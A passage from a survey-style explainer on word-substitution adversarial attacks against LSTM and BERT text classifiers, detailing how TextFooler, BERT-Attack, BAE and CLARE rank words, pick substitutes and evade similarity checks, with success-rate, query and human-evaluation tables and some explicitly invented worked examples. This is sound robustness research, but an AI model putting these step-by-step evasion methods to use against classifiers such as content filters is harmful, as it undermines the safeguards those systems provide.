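Zang and colleagues ran the earlier attacks on the same texts, each at most 100 words long, and changed at most 25% of the words. The attack in the third row of the table combines HowNet's substitutes with the search from PWWS.

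| Attack | LSTM: IMDB | LSTM: SST | LSTM: SNLI | BERT: IMDB | BERT: SST | BERT: SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 86.9% | 67.7% | 44.4% | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| PWWS | 87.2% | 73.3% | 57.7% | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Sememes, greedy | 95.2% | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| Sememes, particle swarm | 100.0% | 93.8% | 73.4% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

Most of the improvement over PWWS against the LSTM came from the longer lists of substitutes, but the search contributed at least as much as the lists against BERT. In a controlled comparison, *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) also found that particle swarms were among the most successful search methods but needed very many queries. They found that the genetic algorithm and PWWS often did worse than simple greedy search.

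The genetic attack's 44.4% success rate on SNLI is far below the 70% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported. Both experiments set the same limit on changes but attacked different networks.

Zang and colleagues also had crowd workers label 200 SST sentences from each attack. The majority label matched the official one for 90% of the original sentences but only 65.5% to 74.5% of the altered ones, and the differences between attacks were not statistically significant. If 70.5% of the sememe attack's successes against the LSTM kept their label, its success rate would fall from 93.8% to about 66%. Correcting the genetic attack's rate in the same way would lower it from 67.7% to about 44%.

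Loosening an attack's constraints can raise its success rate by more than it raises the rate of valid examples. Zang and colleagues allowed the genetic attack 20 neighbours instead of eight, doubled the maximum distance and kept ten candidates after language-model filtering instead of four. Its success rate against the LSTM on SST rose from 67.7% to 90.3%, but the share of altered sentences that kept their label fell from 65.5% to 59.5%. Counting only the successes that kept their label reduces the gain from almost 23 points to about nine.

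## TextFooler and the attack on BERT, 2019

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler in July 2019, hardly anyone had attacked a BERT text classifier, and there was reason to expect BERT to be harder to fool than an LSTM. A word-level LSTM starts from fixed embeddings, while BERT's representation of each word depends on the words around it. In *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, Chen, Ji and Evans argued that this makes BERT more robust to substitutes that don't quite fit their context. They used the genetic attack to alter film reviews for an LSTM and a BERT classifier with nearly the same accuracy, and required at least 70% confidence in the wrong label. The attack succeeded on 93.5% of reviews against the LSTM and 45.5% against BERT. In a second version of the test, with separate data for validating and attacking the models, the rates were 36.75% and 27%.

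Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, attacked Yelp review classifiers, including a smaller BERT without pre-training, by changing one word per review.

| Replacement | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A synonym | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Any word, at the review's weakest spot | 79% | 52% | 53% |

Hsieh and colleagues also looked at attention scores, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each word. Replacing "my" with "cello" in "I truly enjoyed my visit here" lowered the LSTM's weight on "enjoyed" from 0.53 to 0.31. BERT's weights barely changed when the attack replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed", but its prediction flipped.

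The 6% success rate with synonyms is weak evidence of how a stronger attack would perform, because each attempt changed only one word. TextFooler changes as many words as necessary, starting with the most influential. It cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still cites it as evidence that BERT-based models can be fooled.

### Ranking words by deletion

TextFooler first queries the victim with the whole text, then with each word deleted in turn. Below, X is the text, Y is the original label and F_Y is the victim's confidence in Y. If deleting a word w leaves the label unchanged, its importance is:

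I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the deletion changes the label from Y to Z, the score also includes the rise in confidence in Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

With two labels, the second formula simply doubles the score, because whatever confidence Y loses, Z gains. It doesn't affect the ranking either. A deletion that flips the label must push the confidence in Y below 0.5, so it already causes a larger fall than any deletion that doesn't. With more labels, the second formula can change the order, as in this invented example from a news classifier:

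| Text | World | Business | Sci/Tech | Sports | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole item | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| Without word A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Without word B | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38 |

Word A causes the larger fall in World, but deleting word B changes the label to Business, so TextFooler starts with B.

The attack then removes stop words from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The stop word list in TextAttack, an open-source toolkit with its own version of TextFooler, includes "not", "no" and "never". That version therefore can't replace the "not" in "not a bad film", even though deleting it might affect the prediction most.

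### Finding and choosing a substitute

TextFooler takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. Find up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine similarity to the word above a set minimum.
2. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the texts before and after with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Discard the candidate if the similarity is too low.
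4. Query the victim with the candidates that are left. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop.
5. Otherwise, choose the candidate that lowers the confidence in the original label most, and move on to the next word. If none lowers it, leave the word as it was.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

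The first three steps differ between the paper and the released code. Jin and colleagues give the minimum word similarity as 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found that the code used 0.5, which allows less similar words. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) report in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the genetic attack had used 0.75. TextFooler's code also lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

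The paper gives no number for the threshold of its sentence-similarity test. The code measures the angle between the two sentence vectors and requires 1 minus the angle to be at least 0.5, but it omits the usual division of the angle by π. The largest permitted angle is therefore 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.878. This slip made the test much stricter, since the same setting with the division would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees.

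In TextAttack's version, the test covers only a window of 15 words around the swap. It compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. TextAttack also accepts any text shorter than the window without testing it.

These filters matter because most of the neighbours are poor substitutes. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News items. They checked the neighbours against WordNet:

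| Type of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

This probably looks somewhat worse than it is, because WordNet's synonym lists are short and may omit usable near-synonyms. But the neighbours of "team" included "appliance", "computer" and "chore" as well as "squad", and those of "private" included "soldier" and "camera".

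### The attack on one film review

Jin and colleagues quote this negative review from MR: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the word-level LSTM under attack labeled the result positive. MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you* used the same sentence when it announced the attack in February 2020.

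The paper doesn't print the scores behind this example, so the numbers below are invented, as are the rejected candidates. Suppose the victim gives the original review a 0.95 probability of being negative. Deleting each word in turn gives these top scores:

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| estranged | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| situations | 0.85 | 0.10 |
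| totally | 0.88 | 0.07 |

TextFooler then goes through the list in order. Each row shows the text with the changes made so far plus one candidate. The minimum similarity is 0.878.

| Word | Candidate | Similarity | Probability of "negative" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | artificial | 0.95 | 0.91 | Not chosen |
| contrived | engineered | 0.93 | 0.80 | Chosen: lowest probability |
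| estranged | alienated | 0.94 | 0.84 | Not chosen: raises the probability |
| situations | locations | 0.85 | – | Fails the similarity test |
| situations | circumstances | 0.96 | 0.62 | Chosen: lowest probability |
| totally | perfectly | 0.92 | 0.31 | Changes the label, but less similar |
| totally | fully | 0.97 | 0.44 | Chosen: changes the label, most similar |

The attack leaves "estranged" in the review because the only candidate replacement would raise the victim model's confidence in the correct label. Two candidates for "totally" change the label, and the attack picks the one closer in meaning, even though the other, "perfectly", would lower that confidence further.

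The finished text differs from the original in three of its 12 words, or 25%, compared with an average of 14.9% for the LSTM on MR. TextAttack's version skips the similarity test for reviews this short, so it would let "locations" through.

### Why the number of queries grows with length

Ranking takes one query for the whole text and one for each word. Each word that the attack then tries to replace takes at most 50 more, and usually fewer because of the filters:

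queries = 1 + number of words + (words tried × candidates per word)

The first part grows exactly in line with the length of the text. The second does so roughly, if the attack has to try a similar share of the words in short and long texts. Jin and colleagues report these averages for BERT:

| Dataset | Words per text | Queries | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 166 | 8.3 |
| AG's News | 43 | 357 | 8.3 |
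| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 5.4 |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Fake news | 885 | 4,403 | 5.0 |

On IMDB, ranking the words took about 216 of the 1,134 queries, which left about 918 for testing candidates. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review, and testing 50 candidates for each of 13 words would take only 650 queries. The attack must therefore have used many queries on words that it left unchanged, or on reviews where it failed after trying every eligible word.

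Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy search tests every word again after each swap, so the number of queries grows roughly with the square of the text's length if longer texts also need more swaps. TextFooler avoids this by ranking the words only once, but the ranking can become outdated as the text changes. Hundreds of queries per text may still be too many for an attacker who has to pay for them or avoid notice. Li and Yang (2022) reduced the average number of queries in such attacks by a factor of 3 to 30 in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*.

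### What the ranking and the similarity test contribute

To measure the effect of the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words. They kept the rest of the attack and the share of changed words the same. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Dataset | Before the attack | Words chosen by importance | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
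| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

On MR, the attack succeeded 87% of the time when it ranked words by importance and 21% when it chose them at random. Random choice had its highest success rate on SNLI, where the hypotheses are so short that a random pick is more likely to hit an important word. Because the share of changed words was fixed, the test shows that ranking makes each change more effective. A random attack that could keep changing words would presumably fool BERT more often but damage the text more.

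Removing the similarity test had a smaller effect. Each cell gives the result with the test and then without it, again for BERT.

| Dataset | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% → 6.2% | 16.7% → 14.8% | 166 → 131 |
| IMDB | 13.6% → 11.2% | 6.1% → 4.0% | 1,134 → 884 |
| SNLI | 4.0% → 3.6% | 18.5% → 18.3% | 60 → 57 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 9.6% → 7.9% | 15.2% → 14.5% | 78 → 70 |

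Without the test, the attack becomes easier in every column, since it can use stronger substitutes and finish sooner, but the resulting texts are worse. "Melrose place" became "melrose spot" with the test and "melrose mise" without it. In a review that called some computer-animated faces "very expressive", "expressive" became "affective" with the test and "diction" without it. "Affective" is hardly a synonym either, and the part-of-speech filter should have rejected "diction", which is a noun.

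The test had almost no effect on SNLI. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in meaning when sentences are short. Chiang and Lee found a more general weakness. In AG's News items, replacing words with antonyms lowered the encoder's similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. A test of this kind can reject a wildly unsuitable word, but it can't reliably detect whether a sentence's meaning has changed.

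### Human judgements and admitted errors

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 MR reviews altered to attack the LSTM and 100 SNLI pairs altered to attack BERT. Two native English speakers with a university-level education completed each task.

| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Agreement between labels for original and altered texts | 92% | 85% |
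| Similarity to the original (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, the judges rated each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The label agreement is good evidence that most of the MR reviews kept their sentiment. The evidence is weaker for SNLI, where people gave about one altered pair in seven a different label from the original. Some of these differences may be ordinary disagreement between readers.

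The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences with different meanings similar because they share most of their words. They found that thresholds strict enough to preserve meaning cut TextFooler's success rate by more than 70 percentage points. The judges were also not shown any altered news items, although TextFooler changed 22% of the words in AG's News to fool BERT. In one item quoted by Chiang and Lee, it changed "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight" to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

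One of Jin and colleagues' examples of fluent output is doubtful, because the original and altered texts were probably swapped. They praise the phrase "the big metaphorical wave", which comes from a film review. The altered version, as printed, says that the film "cuts to the core" and shows what it means "to face your fears", while the printed original has "cuts to the knot" and "face your scares". If the texts were swapped, the phrase they praise was the critic's own, and TextFooler produced the awkward version.

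Jin and colleagues acknowledge three kinds of error. The first comes from words with several meanings, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "give evidence of", close to "testify", but here it means "display". The second is bad grammar. For example, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". They attribute this to "biking" being both a noun and a verb. The released code allows noun-verb swaps, so it would permit the same mistake. The third is a change that matters only for a particular task, such as replacing "kid" with "girl" in an entailment pair.

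"Is BERT Really Robust?" suggests using hand-written rules to filter out the grammatical errors that TextFooler's substitutions introduce. Unlike the genetic attack, TextFooler has no language model to check how well a substitute fits its context.

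## Substitutes proposed by a language model: BERT-Attack and BAE, 2020

TextFooler looks up a word's neighbours without considering the sentence, so it gets the same list for "poor" whether the text is about service or money. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list might offer "broke" instead of "terrible", which fits the context. In a real case, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "a portrait of grace" to "a spitting of grace", presumably because "spitting image" is close to "portrait".

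The genetic attack had used a language model to remove such candidates, but a filter can't add better ones. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added a small GPT-2 model to TextFooler to discard words that did not fit the context, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG's News fell from 56.1% to 23.1%. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from April 2020, instead use a masked language model to propose the substitutes. Such a model learns to predict hidden words from their context, so its suggestions should already fit the sentence.

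### How BERT-Attack works

BERT-Attack can use one BERT to attack another. The victim is a BERT fine-tuned as a classifier (or some other model), and the attacker has a copy of the ordinary pre-trained BERT, which still predicts words. Li and colleagues, a different team from TextBugger's, designed the attack as follows:

1. Replace each word in turn with BERT's mask token and query the victim. The word's importance is the fall in the victim's score for the correct label.
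2. Sort the words by importance and keep only the top share, ε.
3. Run the original text, with nothing masked, through the pre-trained BERT once. Record the K highest-scoring predictions at every position.
4. Take the most important word not yet tried and remove stop words from its candidates. In sentiment tasks, remove antonyms too.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text and query the victim. If the label changes, stop.
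6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the score for the correct label most, and go back to step 4.

According to correspondence quoted in the code of TextAttack, K was 48 on every dataset, and ε was 40% on most.

Step 3 uses no queries, because the attacker runs that copy of BERT. It also replaces the genetic attack's repeated language-model checks with a single pass. However, BERT generates all the candidates from the original text, so they don't reflect earlier swaps. If the attack has already changed "film" to "meal", the candidates for the next word still suit a film.

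BERT-Attack also checks meaning less closely than TextFooler. It accepts the first candidate that changes the label, while TextFooler picks the most similar one that does. It also doesn't test sentence similarity during the search. Li and colleagues discarded dissimilar texts afterwards, using thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI, according to the correspondence in TextAttack's code. TextFooler's code required 0.878. A threshold close to 0 rejects almost nothing when two texts share most of their words.

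### Why the word stays visible

BERT-Attack leaves the original word in the input when BERT predicts substitutes for it, instead of masking it. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat". If "cat" were masked, BERT could not recover it, since "I like the dog" is just as fluent. With "cat" left in, BERT's predictions at that position depend on the word as well as the context, so they are more likely to be close to it in meaning. Masking would also require a separate pass through BERT for every word.

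Chiang and Lee ran the same WordNet check on BERT's top 30 predictions as on TextFooler's neighbour lists, once with the word masked and once with it visible. (Their paper has the attacks the wrong way round, describing BERT-Attack as the one that masks and BAE as the one that doesn't.)

| Average number out of 30 | BERT, word masked | BERT, word visible | Counter-fitted neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
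| Synonyms in the right sense | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| Antonyms | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 |

Leaving the word visible to BERT produces more synonyms, but still fewer than the neighbour lists that BERT-Attack was meant to improve on. The comparison may favour those lists, since it covers only words that TextFooler managed to replace. Even so, it suggests that BERT's candidates fit the sentence better than they preserve its meaning.

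Other researchers looked for a compromise between masking the word and leaving it visible. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, had already hidden the word partially by applying dropout to its embedding, which sets some of the numbers to zero at random. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, masked the word but also gave BERT the original sentence, because BERT might otherwise replace "love" in "I love this movie" with "hate". They then removed candidates that were too far from the original word in the counter-fitted embeddings. Their attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 9.5% by changing 4.2% of the words, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. They acknowledged that some candidates were still not synonyms.

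### Words in several pieces

BERT splits rare words into sub-words and makes a separate prediction for each one. To replace such a word, BERT-Attack forms every combination of the top K predictions, with one prediction per sub-word, and joins each combination into a word. It then uses BERT to calculate each combination's perplexity, which is lower when the sub-words are more predictable, and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity.

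A word in t pieces has K^t combinations. With K = 48, the number rises quickly:

| Pieces | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 110,592 |
| 4 | 5,308,416 |

The available code handles this in different ways. OpenAttack, another open-source toolkit, uses only the top four predictions for each piece and scores at most 24 combinations. TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* scores every combination and sorts them by perplexity, but then takes the first K valid words in the order it generated them, so the scoring takes a lot of time and has no effect on the result. TextAttack now sets K to 8 by default to keep the running time manageable, which reduces a three-piece word to 512 combinations. This default also leaves at most eight candidates for ordinary words, so tests that use it may make BERT-Attack look weaker than it is.

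The sub-word step brought only a modest improvement. Without it, the attack skips words that BERT splits, and BERT's after-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MultiNLI. The step added little time in Li and colleagues' measurements:

| Attack | Seconds per IMDB review |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack without the sub-word step | 14.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 16.0 |
| TextFooler | 42.4 |
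| Genetic attack | 2,582 |

An extra 1.8 seconds per review seems too short to score 110,592 combinations for each three-piece word. The version that Li and colleagues timed probably used some shortcut, as OpenAttack does.

### How much the order matters

Li and colleagues also tested the importance ranking on MultiNLI, where BERT's accuracy before the attack was 85.1%.

| Order of replacement | After-attack accuracy | Words changed |
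|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

BERT-Attack succeeded on 68% of the pairs that BERT had classified correctly, even when the attack started with the least important words. TextFooler's ranking seemed to matter much more, but Jin and colleagues had fixed the share of changed words in their test, whereas BERT-Attack could make up for a bad order by changing more words. The texts were also short, so an attack that was allowed to change up to 40% of the words could soon reach an important one.

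### What readers made of the altered texts

BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy slightly further than TextFooler did on most tasks and usually changed fewer words. To check the quality of the altered texts, Li and colleagues asked three people to label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of IMDB and MultiNLI, mixed together. The majority label was correct for 91% of the original IMDB reviews and 85% of the altered ones. For MultiNLI, the figures were 90% for the original pairs and only 70% for the altered ones. Grammar scores fell less, from 3.9 to 3.7 out of 5 on IMDB and from 4.0 to 3.6 on MultiNLI.

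The six-point drop on IMDB could be due to chance with samples of this size, but the 20-point drop on MultiNLI almost certainly isn't. Li and colleagues suggest that the two sentences in a pair share many words, and that changing these makes the pair harder to judge. A simpler explanation is that many of the swaps changed the correct answer. The antonym filter applies only to sentiment tasks, and the similarity threshold for MultiNLI was close to zero, so almost nothing prevented BERT-Attack from replacing "cat" with "dog".

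One example in the BERT-Attack paper is a borderline case. The premise is "Some rooms have balconies", the hypothesis is "All of the rooms have balconies off of them", and the correct label is contradiction. BERT-Attack changed "Some" to "Many", and the classifier switched to neutral. The words are not synonyms, since three rooms in a hotel of 100 are "some" but not "many". Contradiction may still be the correct label, because both words usually suggest "not all". In strict logic, though, neither word rules out "all", so neutral would be a reasonable answer to both versions. With a hypothesis such as "Only a few rooms have balconies", the same swap would clearly change the correct answer.

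Li and colleagues write that their changes to reviews and inference examples do not mislead human judges. This seems inconsistent with their own MultiNLI result. The review examples are more convincing. In the printed extract from a hostile review of a television adaptation of *Northanger Abbey*, the only change is from "story" to "plot", yet the classifier switched from negative to positive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes proposes antonyms or irrelevant words.

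### BAE: masking and inserting

BAE keeps most of TextFooler's procedure but takes its candidates from BERT. It ranks words by the effect of deleting them, masks the most important one and considers BERT's top 50 predictions for the gap. BAE can also insert a word by placing a mask beside an existing word and filling it in the same way. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions: replacing a word, inserting one next to it, doing either, and doing both.

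Masking makes the choice of filters more important, because BERT may well fill the gap left by "good" in "the food was good" with "bad". BAE removes stop words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms from the candidate replacements. A replacement must also be the same part of speech as the original word, and the new text must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.

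The similarity test was much weaker in practice than you would expect from that number. In an email quoted in TextAttack's code, one of BAE's developers explains that the test compared a window of 15 words. For texts shorter than the window, the threshold was only 0.1, which the developer says meant almost always accepting the new text. In four of the seven datasets, the average text was shorter than 15 words. As in TextFooler, the test also compared each new text with the version just before the latest change, not with the original.

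The table excludes one dataset of very short phrases and shows BERT's accuracy on the three others with the most test texts. The task in Subj is to classify sentences as subjective or objective, and the task in TREC is to classify questions by type.

| Attack | MR | Subj | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| TextFooler | 30.7% | 69.5% | 42.8% |
| BAE, replace | 44.1% | 77.2% | 37.2% |
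| BAE, insert | 32.1% | 74.6% | 32.2% |
| BAE, replace or insert | 20.3% | 64.0% | 23.6% |
| BAE, replace and insert | 19.2% | 58.5% | 20.2% |

BAE's replacements alone did worse than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because the attacking BERT and the victim started from the same parameters, so the proposed words may not change the victim's internal representations much. BAE's advantage over TextFooler against BERT therefore came mainly from insertions. Some insertions should have made the original label more obvious. For example, one version of BAE changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative.

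Three annotators per text labeled the sentiment of original and altered texts from three datasets. They correctly labeled 90% to 96% of the originals, 84% to 85% of the texts with BAE's replacements, and 79% to 83% of TextFooler's. For texts with both replacements and insertions, they were correct on 79% to 84%. On average, they were less accurate on these than on texts with replacements alone, although the sentence encoder had rated these as more similar to the originals. An inserted word leaves all the original words in place, which seems to raise the encoder's score even if the new word changes the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan concluded that the encoder's scores can't replace human evaluation.

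### CLARE: replacing, inserting and merging

CLARE, an attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced in September 2020, replaces and inserts words but can also merge two neighbouring words into one. For example, it can mask "New York" and fill the gap with "York". It uses a small version of RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, to fill the gaps.

CLARE tries all three edits at every position. A candidate must have a high enough probability under the language model, and the new text must be similar enough to the original. Of the candidates that pass, CLARE picks the one for which the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability. It keeps the best edit for each position, then applies these edits, starting with the most effective, until the predicted label changes. The ranking depends on the available substitutes, as in PWWS, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE rank the words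 before looking for substitutes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran three attacks against BERT on texts of up to 100 words. The original news items had a perplexity of 63, where higher perplexity means that GPT-2 predicts the text less well.

| Attack | Success rate, Yelp | Success rate, AG's News | Words changed, AG's News | Perplexity, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 |
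| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 |

CLARE's advantage on AG's News came partly from combining three kinds of edit. Its success rate was 68.1% with insertions alone, 66.7% with replacements alone and 47.2% with merges alone. The language model's probability threshold lowered the success rate far more than the similarity test did. Removing the threshold raised the success rate to 95.7% but nearly doubled the perplexity to 163, while removing the similarity test raised the success rate only to 82.4%.

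According to TextAttack, CLARE's similarity threshold was 0.7, again over a window of 15 words. That threshold allows fluent edits that change the facts. In a MultiNLI premise about a failed spell, CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened". In a baseball report, it changed the location from Los Angeles to Milwaukee. The report now gives the wrong location, but it is a valid adversarial example for a topic classifier because its topic is still sport.

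Crowd workers compared CLARE's and TextFooler's versions of 300 news items. They judged CLARE's closer in meaning to the original 56% of the time and TextFooler's 16% of the time, and were undecided on the rest. They also preferred CLARE's grammar and fluency by 42% to 9%. However, they had been told to ignore differences in names and numbers when they compared meanings. Nouns accounted for 64% of CLARE's replacements, so the workers may have disregarded some of its most serious changes. When workers labeled the topics, their answers matched the official label for 68% of CLARE's texts, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals.

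## Reported success rates against LSTMs and BERT compared

The published results improve from the genetic attack to TextFooler to BERT-Attack for only some victim models and datasets. The table collects the results on four datasets. All the SNLI attacks change only the hypothesis. A dash means the paper gives no figure. Where a row has accuracies before and after the attack, the success rate is the drop divided by the original accuracy.

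| Dataset | Victim | Attack | Accuracy before → after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | Genetic | 90% → – | 97% | 14.7% | – |
| IMDB | LSTM | TextFooler | 89.8% → 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDB | LSTM | BERT-Attack | 89.8% → 10.2% | 88.6% | 2.7% | – |
| IMDB | BERT | Genetic | 90.9% → 45.7% | 49.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| IMDB | BERT | TextFooler | 90.9% → 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
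| IMDB | BERT | BERT-Attack | 90.9% → 11.4% | 87.5% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Yelp | LSTM | TextFooler | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.8% | 10.6% | 629 |
| Yelp | LSTM | BERT-Attack | 96.0% → 1.1% | 98.9% | 4.7% | – |
| Yelp | BERT | Genetic | 95.6% → 31.0% | 67.6% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| Yelp | BERT | TextFooler | 95.6% → 6.6% | 93.1% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp | BERT | BERT-Attack | 95.6% → 5.1% | 94.7% | 4.1% | 273 |
| AG's News | LSTM | TextFooler | 91.3% → 3.8% | 95.8% | 18.6% | 273 |
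| AG's News | BERT | Genetic | 94.2% → 51.0% | 45.9% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| AG's News | BERT | TextFooler | 94.2% → 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG's News | BERT | BERT-Attack | 94.2% → 10.6% | 88.7% | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI | Summed embeddings (no LSTM) | Genetic | 83% → – | 70% | 23% | – |
| SNLI | ESIM (uses LSTMs) | TextFooler | 86.5% → 5.1% | 94.1% | 18.1% | 58 |
| SNLI | BERT | Genetic | 89.4% → 14.7% | 83.6% | 20.8% | 613 |
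| SNLI | BERT | TextFooler | 89.4% → 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |
| SNLI | BERT | BERT-Attack | 89.4% → 7.4% | 91.7% | 12.4% | 16 |
| AG's News | Character CNN with LSTM | HotFlip (not comparable) | 91.7% → – | 98.2% | – | – |
| AG's News | Bidirectional LSTM | DeepWordBug (not comparable) | 90.5% → 21.3% | 76.5% | up to 30 words | – |
| IMDB | LSTM | TextBugger (not comparable) | 90.7% → – | 86.7% | 6.9% | – |

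The last three rows can't be compared with the rest. HotFlip uses gradients to change single characters, and Ebrahimi and colleagues measured its 98.2% success rate with flips alone and no minimum confidence. DeepWordBug can misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average news item. The TextBugger figure is for its white-box version, which also relies mostly on misspellings.

### Where the newer attack did worse

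On IMDB, the genetic attack succeeded against BERT about 50% of the time, TextFooler about 85% and BERT-Attack about 87%. BERT-Attack also changed fewer words than TextFooler on all four datasets. On Yelp, it changed about six words in an average review, while TextFooler changed about 19.

BERT-Attack also reports far fewer queries, though its averages may leave out failed attacks. On SNLI it reports an average of 16 queries. Ranking the eight words of an average hypothesis takes nine of these, which leaves seven for testing candidates. An attack that tried 48 candidates for each of three words and failed would need well over 100.

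The LSTM results are less favourable to BERT-Attack. On IMDB, it cut the LSTM's accuracy to 10.2% and TextFooler cut it to 0.3%, though TextFooler changed about eleven words per review and BERT-Attack about six. BERT-Attack did slightly better than TextFooler on Yelp. On MultiNLI, BERT-Attack cut the accuracy of ESIM, an LSTM-based model for sentence pairs, to 9.6% by changing 21.7% of the words, while TextFooler cut it to 7.7% by changing 14.5%. The MultiNLI comparison is rough because Li and colleagues don't say whether they attacked the premise or the hypothesis in that test.

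TextFooler was also stronger against BERT on SNLI hypotheses, where it left 4.0% accuracy and BERT-Attack left 7.4%. On the longer premises the order reversed:

| SNLI sentence attacked | TextFooler: accuracy left | TextFooler: words changed | BERT-Attack: accuracy left | BERT-Attack: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 4.0% | 18.5% | 7.4% | 12.4% |
| Premise | 20.8% | 33.4% | 16.1% | 9.3% |

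This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that a masked language model generates less suitable words when it has very little context. They suggest combining BERT-Attack with synonym lists for short texts.

The table's results are also mixed on whether BERT is harder to fool than an LSTM. Under TextFooler, BERT kept higher accuracy than the LSTM on IMDB, Yelp and AG's News, and attacking it took more changes and more queries. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, the two models had nearly equal accuracy, at 11.4% for BERT and 10.2% for the LSTM. This may be because BERT-Attack takes its candidates from the same pre-trained model that the BERT classifier is built on, although BAE's developers thought that this would make an attack on BERT weaker.

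BERT-large was not much safer than the base version. When Li and colleagues attacked it, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 12.4% on IMDB and from 97.9% to 8.2% on Yelp. The attack's success rates were therefore 87% and 92%, compared with 87% and 95% against the base version.

### Why the rates resist comparison

TextFooler and BERT-Attack are the easiest pair to compare. Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on the same samples of 1,000 texts that Jin and colleagues used for TextFooler, and the two papers' accuracies for the LSTM and BERT before attack mostly match to the decimal. However, BERT-Attack had a looser similarity test than TextFooler and a cap on changed words, which TextFooler did not have.

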